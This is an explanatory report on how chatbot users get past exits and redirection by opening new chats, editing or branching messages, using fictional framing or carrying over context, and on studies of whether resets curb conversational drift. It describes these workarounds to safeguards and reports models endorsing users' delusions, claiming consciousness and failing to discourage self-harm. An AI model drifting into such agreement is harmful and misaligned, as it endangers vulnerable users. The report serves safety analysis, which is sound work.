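# How users get around chatbot exits and redirection, and whether exits curb drift when memory persists

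## What do exits and redirection do, and what counts as getting around them?

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude write their replies with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a conversation. The companies that run them have built in ways to end or redirect a conversation that is going badly. Most of these measures affect only one conversation, so a user can usually carry on in another.

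In an ordinary case, someone spends the evening writing to a chatbot about a breakup. By midnight the messages are desperate, the chatbot's replies are much more agreeable than they were earlier, and the service closes the chat. The user opens a new window, explains what happened in three sentences, and within a minute is talking about the breakup again. This takes no technical skill, and the user may not think of it as getting around anything.

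In either window, the model works only from its *context*, the text it reads before it writes a reply. This includes instructions from the operator (the company or developer running the service), any memory entries and the conversation so far. At midnight the context held several hours of messages, but in the new window it holds only the operator's instructions, perhaps a few stored facts about the user, and three sentences.

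*Drift* is when a model's behaviour gradually moves away from its intended character over a conversation. For example, a model might respond sceptically to a user who believes he has found a new law of physics, then congratulate him eighty messages later. An *exit* closes the conversation so that nobody can add a message at its end, as happened in the breakup chat. In *redirection*, the model steers the conversation but leaves it open, for example by declining part of a request or giving the number of a crisis line.

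A *memory feature* stores information from past chats and adds some of it to the context of new ones. If a user mentioned last month that her brother was ill, this week's chat may start with a note about him in its context. *Circumvention* is any user action that lets the stopped or redirected exchange continue. This definition doesn't require an intent to defeat a safeguard, although the word usually suggests one. The person who opened a new window at midnight circumvented an exit even if she only wanted to keep talking.

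### Anthropic's exit

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end conversations in its consumer chat apps, mainly for the models' welfare rather than the users'. Anthropic is highly uncertain whether language models have any moral status, but it looks for precautions that are easy to take in case they do, such as letting a model leave an exchange that might distress it. The company also said the feature has "broader relevance to model alignment and safeguards", but did not elaborate.

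The decision drew on tests Anthropic ran before releasing Opus 4. The model strongly preferred not to work on harmful tasks, showed what the company calls a pattern of apparent distress when real users sought harmful content, and tended to end harmful conversations in simulations where it could. The harmful requests included sexual content involving minors and information that would enable large-scale violence. These reactions appeared mostly when users kept pushing after the model had refused several times and tried to redirect the conversation to something productive.

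Anthropic allows Claude to end a chat only when multiple attempts at redirection have failed and there is no hope of a productive exchange, or when the user explicitly asks it to. In Anthropic's example of such a request, Claude warns that the closure is permanent and asks the user to confirm. Anthropic also instructs Claude not to end a chat when the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others, so a person in acute crisis should keep getting replies.

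After an exit, the user can't send new messages in that conversation, but their other conversations continue as before. The two most obvious ways around the exit are part of its design. The user can start a new chat immediately, using a button at the bottom of the closed one. They can also edit or retry an earlier message, which creates a *branch*, a second version of the conversation that keeps everything before that message and continues differently from there. Anthropic deliberately left branches available so that people would not lose long conversations that mattered to them.

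An account ban is much more severe than Anthropic's exit because it applies to a person rather than a single thread. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that, after a serious offence, the company may disable the account, ban the user's other accounts and take steps to detect new ones.

Anthropic expected the vast majority of users never to encounter the exit, even when discussing very controversial subjects. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* reports that its writer tried to trigger the exit, but the model "just kept chatting". One attempt by one journalist is weak evidence of how often the exit is triggered, though it is consistent with a high threshold for ending a conversation.

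It is harder to establish which models have the exit now. Anthropic removed Opus 4 and 4.1 from Claude's model selector in January 2026, according to its *Release notes* (2026), and no entry there from October 2025 to November 2026 mentions the exit. The exit is also absent from *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's German-language page of the standing instructions it placed before every conversation with that model as of September 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, Askell and Carlsmith write that the company has given "some Claude models" the ability to end conversations with abusive users, but those could be just the two withdrawn models. Newer models may have the exit without any announcement, or Anthropic may have dropped it when it removed Opus 4.1. If only some models have it, users could also get around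 it by switching to one that doesn't, since Claude lets them change models in the middle of a conversation.

Since then, discussion of the exit has mostly concerned whether it is good for the model, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the technical report that accompanies the model) describes a test in which five models chose between measures for their own welfare and a small benefit to a user, such as saving several hours of work. They chose the ability to end interactions only 23% of the time, the lowest figure for any measure, compared with 88% for forming lasting relationships. Yet according to *Claude Code*, an outside page of notes on that system card, Mythos Preview consistently raised the lack of such a tool in Anthropic's programming product when interviewers asked about its welfare. In July 2026 the blogger thezvi, in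 *Claude Opus 5*, listed a right to end conversations among the stronger views that Opus 5 shared with Mythos 5. The commentary *Opus 4.8 Part 2* concedes that Opus 4.8 gives the ability low priority, but argues for providing it anyway because it would take so little to provide. These sources offer no data on whether an exit is good for the user.

### The main kinds of redirection

Exits are so rare that a user in a sensitive conversation is far more likely to be redirected. The mildest form of redirection is the partial refusal. OpenAI trains for this with a method it calls safe completions. *Helping people when they need it most* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the method as being as helpful as possible within safety limits, sometimes by giving a general answer where a detailed one could be unsafe. Anthropic similarly asks Claude not to advise on doses or combinations of illegal drugs, but still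 to give the signs of an overdose and explain when to get help.

A crisis referral points the user to people outside the chat. When someone expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT directs them to the 988 crisis line in the United States, to Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and to an international directory of helplines elsewhere. A model can also decline to go along with a belief while taking the feeling behind it seriously. In a sample exchange from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a frightened user writes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts. ChatGPT tells him that no outside force can do that, offers a grounding exercise and suggests that he talk to a professional, a doctor or someone he trusts. Claude is instructed to watch for mental health problems that become clear only as a conversation develops, to raise its concerns kindly, and to redirect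 the conversation if necessary.

Break reminders respond to time spent, whatever the topic. ChatGPT suggests a pause during very long sessions. Claude has had optional reminders since July 2026, and the user chooses how much daily use triggers one and can also set quiet hours. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* states that neither the reminders nor the quiet hours are a hard lock. The user can snooze or dismiss a reminder, and can click "Continue" to keep chatting during quiet hours.

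Rerouting lets the conversation continue but changes the model that answers. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations that had begun with other models to safer ones. OpenAI also uses classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. When the company detects a user planning to harm other people, it sends the conversation to human reviewers, who can ban the account.

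These measures concern a small share of users that still amounts to many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For every hundred million weekly users, that would be 150,000 and 70,000 people, with some overlap. OpenAI cautions that such rare events are hard to measure and that its estimates may change substantially.

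### What OpenAI admitted about long conversations

In August 2025, after what it called "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT in acute crises, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against its safeguards. This is drift as defined above.

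The admission gives the best reason to think that ending a chat might help. If safeguards hold up best in short exchanges, a fresh chat should make them more reliable again. But the fresh chat also lacks the earlier warning signs. If someone spends an hour describing despair and then asks a neutral-sounding question in a new chat, the question looks the same as it would from anyone else. In the same post, OpenAI said it was researching how to make the model respond appropriately when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later starts another. In 2026 it introduced safety summaries, which are short, temporary notes about earlier signs of serious risk that ChatGPT can use in later chats.

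OpenAI's models have improved within single long conversations. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI built a set of long conversations about self-harm and suicide, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail in them. Its latest models stayed above 95% reliability. The following May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations had improved by a further 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting levels for the 50% and 16% figures, so readers cannot calculate failure rates from them.

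These are real gains on the failure that OpenAI had described, but they concern acute danger. A model could do well on all of these tests and still come to agree, over eighty messages, that a user has overturned physics. The long-conversation results are weak evidence either way about that slower drift. Anthropic evidently has some version of the general problem too, since it can append a reminder to a user's message with the stated purpose of helping Claude keep to its instructions over long conversations.

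### Four routes

Users get past exits and redirection in four main ways. They open a new chat. They edit an earlier message and continue on a branch. They use *fictional reframing*, which means presenting a request as part of a story, a character or a role-play so that it doesn't read as their own wish. They carry over the old context, either by pasting text from the earlier conversation or through a memory feature. People can combine these, as the user in the breakup case did when she opened a new chat and typed in a summary of the old one.

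| Route | What it removes | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| New chat | The earlier conversation, including its warning signs, the model's refusals and any drift in the replies | The operator's instructions, any memory entries, and whatever the user still believes and wants |
| Edited message | The original wording of that message and everything after it, including a refusal or an exit | Everything before the edit, with any drift that had built up by then |
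| Fictional reframing | The appearance that the request is the user's own wish | The substance of the request and, if the user stays in the same chat, the whole conversation |
| Carried context | The closure itself, and any refusals the user leaves out of the pasted text | Whatever the user pastes or the memory feature supplies, which may include drift |

The important factor for drift is the *carry-over*, the part of an earlier chat's drift that is present at the start of the next. Starting an empty chat with no memory entries and branching from one message before the exit both count as circumvention, but the empty chat should have no carry-over on the model's side, while the branch keeps nearly all of the earlier drift.

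When a refusal is lost from the context, the caution that followed from it can be lost too, because some of the rules that companies give their models last only as long as the conversation. In its September 2026 instructions, Anthropic tells Claude that once it has declined to reproduce a song's lyrics, it should keep declining reworded requests "for the rest of that conversation". If a user shows signs of disordered eating, Claude should give no precise diet or exercise figures anywhere else in the conversation. Both rules depend on earlier messages, which are missing from a new chat. Without a memory entry on the subject, the model has to pick up the signs again from what the user writes.

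### Continuing without evading

Many people who take these routes are not trying to evade anything. People routinely open a new chat to start a task, and Anthropic puts the button for it directly under the closed conversation. They edit messages to correct a mistake or to rescue weeks of work from a thread that ended badly, and Anthropic kept branches open for that second purpose. Novelists ask for fiction as part of their work. Where memory is switched on, part of an old conversation may return without anyone deciding to bring it back. Anthropic has offered memory to everyone on Claude, including free users, since March 2026.

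Even a fictional frame can come from the chatbot. In 2025 OpenAI gave the example of someone who has not slept for two nights, feels invincible and enthusiastically says he can drive around the clock. The company wrote that ChatGPT might fail to recognise the danger or might infer that he is playing, and could then reinforce the idea by exploring it with curiosity. But he is sincere and has disguised nothing. A count of how often conversations continue after an exit or a redirection would include people like him, so it would be a poor measure of how many users try to get around a safeguard.

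Anthropic built its exit to deal with persistent abuse, not to curb drift. An abusive user keeps pushing after each refusal until the last-resort rule applies. In a *delusional spiral*, a series of exchanges in which a user and a chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs, the user may be friendly throughout and the model may refuse nothing, so the condition for an exit may never be met. If the spiral turns into an emergency, the instruction about imminent risk keeps the chat open. Ending a distressing exchange is enough to spare the model, even if the user opens a new chat ten seconds later, but an exit curbs drift only if the next chat goes better, and the user begins that chat with the same beliefs and often some of the same text.

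## What does the model still see after a new chat or an edited message?

The model keeps nothing from one reply to the next, so the service determines how much of the old text reaches a new chat. Each time a user sends a message, the service assembles the context again from the instructions, any memory entries, the transcript so far and the new message. It then adds the model's reply to the transcript, so the context for the next message includes that exchange too.

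A fault in a WordPress chatbot plug-in shows that the model depends entirely on that transcript. A user posting as drharpertherapy found that the plug-in sent the model its instructions and the user's messages but none of the model's replies, so the chatbot could never repeat its last reply word for word when asked.

Editing a message shortens the transcript by design. According to Ably's *Edit and regenerate*, a guide for chat app developers, the app cuts the history at the edited message, adds the new wording and sends only the result to the model. The context then contains no sign that the conversation once went on longer.

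### A conversation closed at turn 60

Suppose a man talks to a chatbot for 60 turns, where a turn is one message and its reply. In the first four he asks ordinary questions about gravity. At turn 5 he presents his own theory, and from about turn 20 the model praises it more and more warmly. At turn 58 he asks the model to write threatening messages to a physicist who ignored him. The model declines, declines again at turn 59, and closes the chat at turn 60.

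At 300 words a turn, that comes to 18,000 words. As of February 2026, ChatGPT accepted up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of input when users selected its Thinking option, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). The conversation would fit easily, so the service would not need to drop the early turns.

| What he does next | Old turns in the context | What else the model reads | What is missing |
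|---|---|---|---|
| Opens a new chat without memory | 0 | The instructions and his new message | The whole conversation |
| Opens a new chat with memory | 0 | The instructions, his new message and a summary, perhaps that he is working on a theory of gravity | The conversation itself, and whatever the summary omits |
| Edits his message at turn 58 | 57 | The instructions, any memory entries and the rewritten message | The original request, both refusals and the exit |
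| Edits his message at turn 5 | 4 | The instructions, any memory entries and the rewritten message | His first account of the theory and everything that followed |

The edit at turn 58 keeps 95% of the conversation, including nearly forty turns of the model's praise, but deletes the only three turns in which the model resisted him. He remembers the refusals and can word his next message accordingly, while the model has no record of them. If he retries turn 58 instead of editing it, the model reads the same 57 turns and request. Its reply may differ, since chat models usually choose their words partly at random.

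The edit at turn 5 is much closer to a new chat. The four remaining turns are ordinary physics questions, so they contain no drift, although he can immediately reintroduce the theory in his rewritten message. A person who wants to continue the conversation from where it stopped has little reason to go back that far.

Whether a new chat includes a memory summary depends on the user's settings. ChatGPT's temporary chats don't use memory by default, but since August 2026 users have been able to turn personalisation on when they start one. Temporary chats in the Gemini chatbot can't provide personalised responses, according to Google's *Use Gemini Apps*.

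### Editing and branching in current products

Claude users can branch from any previous message by clicking "Edit", according to Anthropic's 2025 help text. *What the Edit Button Actually Does in ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (Artificial Ideas, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the three services. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted it and the site checked it in May, so it deserves some caution. According to the article, Claude shows a notice about the new branch while the user is editing, and arrows beside the message lead back to the old version. The model reads only the open branch.

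OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's editing repeatedly, with little explanation. In September 2025 it added a separate command, "Branch in new chat", which copies all the history up to a chosen message into a new chat and leaves the original intact (Ars Technica, *ChatGPT’s new branching feature is a good reminder*, 2025). In early 2026 some users lost the arrows for switching between versions of an edited message. OpenAI then limited edits to the latest message and retries to the latest response, while GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 were current. AI Productivity's *ChatGPT Quietly Restricts Message Editing to Most Recent Prompt Only* cites an OpenAI help page for these limits and notes that the company did not announce them.

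It is unclear whether that limit still applies. By late October 2026, the current version of the help page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, didn't mention editing. In an undated forum thread, *Why did ChatGPT make editing worse?*, a user reports being able to edit messages again but not move freely between versions, and a reply says OpenAI is testing several variants on different groups of users. Another thread, *Restore the Ability to Use Version Arrows in ChatGPT*, describes a version history in which opening an older version means creating a new chat. Editing options probably now vary by account.

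The limit made little difference to circumvention. It would have stopped the man in the example from editing turn 58 after he had sent two more messages, but he could have used "Branch in new chat" after turn 57 and kept the same 57 turns. Mohitupa asked for a way to branch from any message in *Branching conversations for long-term learning and projects*, a post on OpenAI's forum. A reply pointed out that this command already did that and kept all the prior context.

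Google documents less about Gemini. When a user edits a prompt, Gemini regenerates the response, but Google's help page doesn't explain what happens to the old version. When Artificial Ideas tested this in May 2026, the edit permanently overwrote the old prompt and reply. According to Google's *Regenerate or modify responses from Gemini Apps*, users can regenerate only the most recent response. Gemini has its own "Branch in new chat" command, which copies the conversation up to a chosen point, so a Gemini user can also keep 57 turns and drop the last three. The command began rolling out on 22 April 2026, as Jetstream's *Long-Awaited Update* (2026) reported, and reached the phone apps around the start of June.

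In ChatGPT and Gemini, users mostly branch conversations to get around refusals, because exits like Claude's are rare there. When Anthropic introduced its exit, Tom's Guide's *Claude AI can now terminate a conversation* found nothing similar in either product. Since September 2026, ChatGPT has been able to pause or stop a conversation with its GPT-6 Astra model, but it does this to catch cases where the model may have misread its instructions. The user then reviews what happened and decides how to proceed.

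### Why Anthropic left branches open

Anthropic left branches open so that users wouldn't lose long conversations, and complaints about ChatGPT's editing limit suggest that such losses matter to users. In *Restore the Ability to Edit All Messages in ChatGPT*, a user who builds fictional worlds says that changing a detail means going back and continuing the story from that point. Under the limit, each change required another chat, and the user's chat list filled up with branches. Another user, in *ChatGPT Web Update Removed Message Version Arrows (Cannot Access Edited Message History)*, could no longer open a response that had taken 38 minutes to generate. People who post complaints aren't a representative sample, but these uses are ordinary and unrelated to evading safeguards.

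Branching also fits the exit's original purpose, because going back to a message sent before the user became abusive removes the abuse from the context. The model then sees more abuse only if the user starts again. But the same branch would leave most of any drift in place.

Anthropic's reason is therefore good for branches in general but weaker for branches that start just before the exit. Someone with weeks of work in a conversation needs to read it, copy it and continue from a point where it was going well. They rarely need to continue from the message immediately before a refusal, though they may if the exit was a mistake. Anthropic evidently expects some mistakes, since it calls the feature an ongoing experiment and asks users to report surprising uses.

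### What a closed chat leaves behind

A closed Claude chat remains readable, at least at first. Anthropic's screenshot shows the messages still on screen above a bar that reads "Chat ended by Claude". Users must also be able to see an earlier message to edit it. Anthropic's help index, *Using Claude*, lists an article on searching past chats, but Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement whether that search covers closed chats or how long they stay available.

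Anthropic mentions no restriction on copying either, and people can generally copy text that they can read. OpenAI made this easier in ChatGPT in February 2026, when the "select all" shortcut began selecting only the conversation, without the surrounding buttons and menus. ChatGPT turns pasted text of more than 10,000 characters into an attachment, partly so that it doesn't fill the context. The 60-turn transcript would be around ten times that long, but the user can move an attachment back into the message with a click.

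The original text of an edited message can also survive the edit. Several ChatGPT users who lost the version arrows found that their old versions still appeared in search results, although they couldn't open them. j_dub reported the same in *Restore edit message history in ChatGPT*, so OpenAI evidently kept the text. ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, but OpenAI's release notes don't specify whether that includes these hidden versions. If it does, the model might still receive a summary of the 56 turns that the man discarded by editing turn 5.

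ChatGPT users can delete a whole chat or a separate branch but not a single message, according to a forum reply to Bharat_Chourasiya, who had asked for finer control over what ChatGPT keeps (*Delete individual messages*). To remove a delusional spiral, a user would have to delete the original chat and every branch that contains it. Since October 2026, users have also been able to lock a chat, which hides it from their history and search until they enter a PIN. OpenAI could presumably use the same mechanism for chats that it stops, but it has announced no plan to do so.

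Users can even move a transcript to another company's service. In March 2026 Google began letting people upload a ZIP file of their chat history from other AI apps and continue those conversations in Gemini. Google didn't say in its announcement how Gemini treats a conversation that another service had closed.

### Other ways to design branches

The simplest change would be to block edits near the exit. If the service blocked edits to the last ten turns of the example, the man could still edit turn 50 and keep 49 turns, or 82% of the conversation. The block would have to reach back to turn 20 to remove all the praise, and a service would struggle to find that point because drift is gradual. The block would also stop a user from correcting a badly worded message that had triggered a mistaken exit.

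A stricter service could close every branch along with the chat. This would cause the loss that Anthropic wanted to avoid, and would affect people with long projects most. A determined user could still copy the transcript into a new chat in about a minute.

Alternatively, the service could add a note about the exit to the new branch. After an edit at turn 58, the context would hold the first 57 turns and a note that an earlier version had ended after repeated requests for threatening messages. This would restore the warning that the edit removed, though all the praise would still be there. The drawback is that a note about a mistaken exit would appear in every branch, and a novelist trying to rescue a manuscript might find the model unreasonably cautious. A service could reduce this problem by adding the note only to branches that start near the exit and by letting the user see and dispute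 it.

The most promising option for reducing drift is a branch that starts from a summary. Dust, a workplace AI product, already does this. According to Dust's *Branching Conversations*, the new conversation inherits a summary, attachments and tool outputs, but not the full message history. In the example, this would remove all 57 turns while preserving the project. But a summary can still carry drift, especially if the same model writes it after forty turns of praise and describes the theory as a breakthrough. A summary also loses exact wording, which matters a great deal to a novelist whose chapters exist only in the chat and not in attached files.

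## Does starting afresh undo the drift?

A new chat without memory should remove any drift that depended on the old conversation. But the model may still respond badly to the first message, or respond well and then drift again as the user returns to the old subject. Researchers have measured both possibilities, mostly while studying something else, and the results vary too much between models to support a general answer.

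### How soon a new chat can drift

One way to measure drift is from a model's activations, the lists of numbers it produces as it processes text. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used activations to track how far a model had moved from its usual character. They had three openly available models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, such as a jester, an oracle and a consultant, and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations of the models answering normally, then subtracted the average across all roles to get a direction, which they named the Assistant Axis. The further a reply lies towards one end, the more the model is acting as its usual helpful self rather than as some other character.

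They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which another model played the user, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed close to their usual character when the subject was coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. They did so even though the simulated users were not trying to defeat a safeguard. Late-night chats about a breakup are therefore among the conversations where drift is most likely.

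The same experiments suggest that a fresh start might not last long. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends much more on the user's latest message than on where the model was before, although the conversation so far also shapes each message. If that holds for today's chatbots, a new chat starts near the assistant end, and a single raw disclosure can move it away again. In the experiments, messages that revealed emotional vulnerability or pressed the model about its inner experience tended to have this effect. Practical questions and requests for well-defined tasks kept the models near the assistant end, so changing the subject might partly achieve what a new chat does.

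Moving away from the usual character makes harm more likely, though it is not harmful in itself. In a separate test, the further a model had moved in its first reply, the more often it answered a harmful question in its second, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The researchers also corrected drift without ending the conversation, by setting a floor on the axis and pushing the model's activations back up whenever they fell below it. This cut harmful answers to manipulative role-play prompts by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four standard tests of ability. It requires access to the model's internals, so it is an option for companies, not users.

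Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Takes the Couch*, directly tested the effect of removing the conversation history. They treated ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as therapy clients and asked about their pasts. The models' answers described training as a chaotic childhood and safety testing as a betrayal. In a study of 525 sessions, removing the history barely changed how often such themes appeared. The difference was 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41), so a modest effect remains possible. The therapist's manner mattered far more. The models' answers to a standard anxiety questionnaire reached the range considered moderate or severe for humans in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and in none with a neutral one.

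These sessions had no distressed user, and the models were describing themselves, so the result is weak evidence about whether a reset would stop a model from endorsing a user's delusion. But it does show that some odd behaviour comes from the model's training and from how a person addresses it. Deleting the transcript changes neither, so a user who returns in the same tone may get the same replies.

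### What the old conversation contributes

*“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of a new chat. One of the researchers spent 116 turns in ChatGPT playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The model, GPT-5.0 Instant, went along with this belief. By the end it had taken a name and claimed to be conscious, and it was helping Lee keep a log of evidence.

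The researchers then gave this conversation to five models as though each had written the chatbot's side. They tested every model with no history, with the first 50 turns and with all 116. Each time they sent the same 12 messages, in which Lee asked, for example, whether he should stop his psychiatric medication or hide his beliefs from his psychiatrist. Four more messages made sense only after the full history. Human raters scored each reply from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as accepting a delusion as true, and for safe behaviour, such as challenging the delusion or suggesting outside help. The raters did not know which model had written each reply.

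| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Change as the history grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.31 and then 0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 with no history to 2.08 with all of it |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 with no history; no statistically significant change |
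| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 by turn 50, while safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 by turn 50, then slipped to 2.47; no statistically significant change in risk |

The tests with no history are a good approximation of what happens when someone like Lee opens a new chat. He still holds the same beliefs, and his first message shows them, but the model has no record of his earlier chats.

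A new chat would have helped a great deal with GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o's risk score was almost two-thirds lower without the history than with all of it, and Gemini's was more than halved. When Lee asked Gemini whether it was sending messages directly into his mind, it said no without the history and yes with all of it. A new chat would have done little for a Grok user, because Grok often treated Lee's first message as an invitation to write science fiction or horror together, and so went wrong even without earlier turns.

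With GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, starting a new chat would have made the model less cautious, though both were still much safer with no history than the other three models. When Lee asked for experiments to prove that reality was a simulation, GPT-5.2 with no history rejected the theory but still offered him some tests of perception as a way to disprove it. After 50 turns, it refused and warned him that his interpretations were becoming fixed and self-reinforcing. With the full history, it quoted one of his earlier messages back to him as a sign that he was relying on the model too heavily, which it could not have done in a new chat.

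Starting a new chat can therefore erase drift in one model, but in another it can erase caution that built up over the conversation. Users can't easily tell which is happening, especially if the service changes models with little notice.

These results are also relevant to rerouting, because giving GPT-5.0's conversation to GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, as the researchers did, is close to moving a user to a safer model. Both models often apologised for the earlier replies, as if they had written them, and explained why they were changing course. For a user deep in a delusion, this may be better than a new chat, since the model has a record of how the belief developed and can retract the earlier replies.

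The study used only one simulated user and one delusion, and usually one reply for each combination of model, message and history. Later turns were also more extreme, so the study can't separate the effect of length from that of content. The tested models didn't write any of the history, and Opus 4.5 may be better at recognizing a delusional spiral that another model created than one it has gradually slipped into itself. Even in this test, a few of its replies to the full history accepted parts of the delusion while arguing against acting on them.

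### Longer histories from real users

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses chat logs from people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The dataset has 589 conversation excerpts from 18 people, each excerpt up to 20 messages long, with 12,591 messages in all. The tested model read the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A second model judged whether that reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

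To test the effect of a longer history, the researchers added earlier messages from the same conversation before these excerpts. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of replies to the short excerpts and 41.1% of replies when 350 more messages were included. Each additional 100 messages was also associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and about 6 points in behaviour such as professing love for the user. The researchers adjusted both of these estimates for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way earlier in the conversation, so repetition of past replies can't fully explain the increase.

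Removing the 350 messages would have prevented about a quarter of the failures to discourage self-harm. That is an improvement, but someone in danger could not rely on it, because the other failures happened even when the model was given no more than 20 messages. The estimate is also rough, because the self-harm excerpts came from only six people and the two percentages partly describe different conversations, since only long conversations could supply 350 earlier messages.

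This result may be compatible with the one for GPT-5.2, which became safer as the history grew, because the two studies cover different parts of a conversation. GPT-5.2 improved between no history and 50 turns, once the history contained enough evidence that Lee was unwell. Most of the short excerpts in *DelusionEval* already contained some evidence that the user was unwell, so its comparison mainly measures the effect of hundreds of further messages. Both results would make sense if a relatively safe model becomes safer with some context and later loses part of that gain. Opus 4.5's safety score dipped after turn 50, which fits this pattern, but nobody has tested one model over the whole range with the same user.

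On the short excerpts, GPT-5.4 endorsed a delusion in 1.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62.3% for Grok 4.20. For a Grok user, cutting the conversation back to its last few messages would therefore leave most of the problem.

### How well these tests match the apps

A simulated user can't show what a real person would do after a chat ends. Lu and colleagues used models instructed to play users, and Lee was a researcher with a planned storyline. Real chat logs solve only part of the problem, because the user's next message stays the same however well the tested model replies. A real user might accept a warning, argue with it or leave for another service. Someone who opens a new chat also chooses what to mention, and none of these studies tested that choice.

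Most of the tests also bypassed the consumer apps. Nicholls and colleagues sent their messages through an application programming interface (API), which lets software exchange text with a model directly, and added no operator instructions. An app's instructions, memory entries and rerouting could make replies safer or less safe. An audit by Kirgis and others, which Nicholls and colleagues cite, found differences between app and API replies. It also found that one model's safety behaviour had reversed when the auditors retested it two months later.

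The gap might be large for GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies in the *DelusionEval* excerpts. Moore and colleagues found the delusional behaviours they were looking for in 86.2% of the original replies. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts through the API, the figure was 50.3%. They expected a drop because they had chosen the excerpts for their harmful replies, but they think the app's instructions, its memory or a different version of the model may also have contributed. If so, API tests understate how badly some chatbots behaved in ordinary use. These tests also leave out memory features, which other researchers have tested separately.

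Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores are out of date. The finding most likely to last is that old context affects different models in opposite directions.

### Starting from a summary

Summarizing a conversation is a middle course between keeping it and discarding it. Coding tools already do this through *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary when the session gets too long. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined whether compaction also resets drift. They collected 57 long sessions, most of them coding work, from users of Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI.

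At various points in a session, the researchers copied it, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, such as which programming language it liked best, and then deleted the copy. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless text of the same length. A model would typically reply that it had no preferences after the meaningless text, but might simply name Python after hours of real coding. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched an assistant's usual manner.

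In one session of 1,242 turns, replies after the real work scored 0.72 points lower on average. The gap was there at the first measurement and remained after five successive compactions. Across all the sessions, compaction neither reliably reset the drift nor made it worse.

This weakens the case for branching from a summary, but only slightly for emotional conversations. Naming a favourite programming language is harmless, and the drift here was a change of tone. Text from an unrelated session shifted the models' tone by a similar amount, so the cause seems to be real working material in general, which any useful summary will contain. A false belief is more specific, so a careful summary could leave it out or describe it as the user's claim, but nobody in this study tried that.

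The researchers also found a remedy that doesn't require a new chat. They inserted one short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed it how to answer, and this restored the usual tone in nearly all the models they measured. Control exchanges suggested that much of the effect came from the interruption itself, which fits with how strongly the latest message influences the model's position on the Assistant Axis. It is much less clear whether such a reminder would work when a frightened user keeps returning to the same belief.

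### Whether exits come early enough

An exit can limit drift only if it comes before the drift has caused harm. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, provide the one documented example of an exit in a test of this kind. They sent the same 30 messages, one a day, to 15 models. The imaginary user starts by describing stress at work and asking about online tracking. By message 10 he suspects that someone is targeting people like him, and by message 19 he wonders whether other people's denials are part of the manipulation. In the last message, he asks the model to help him expose it as his ally.

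Four trained psychology students rated every reply. The table shows when each model first described the user's state in clinical terms, for example as a possible symptom, instead of treating his worries as questions about technology.

| First clinical description | Models |
|---|---|
| Messages 3 to 7 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (3), Claude Opus 4.5 (5), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (6), GPT-5.1 Instant (7) |
| Message 14 | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
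| Messages 21 to 26 | Claude Opus 4.1 (21), Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o (22), Claude Opus 4 (24), Claude Opus 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (26) |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

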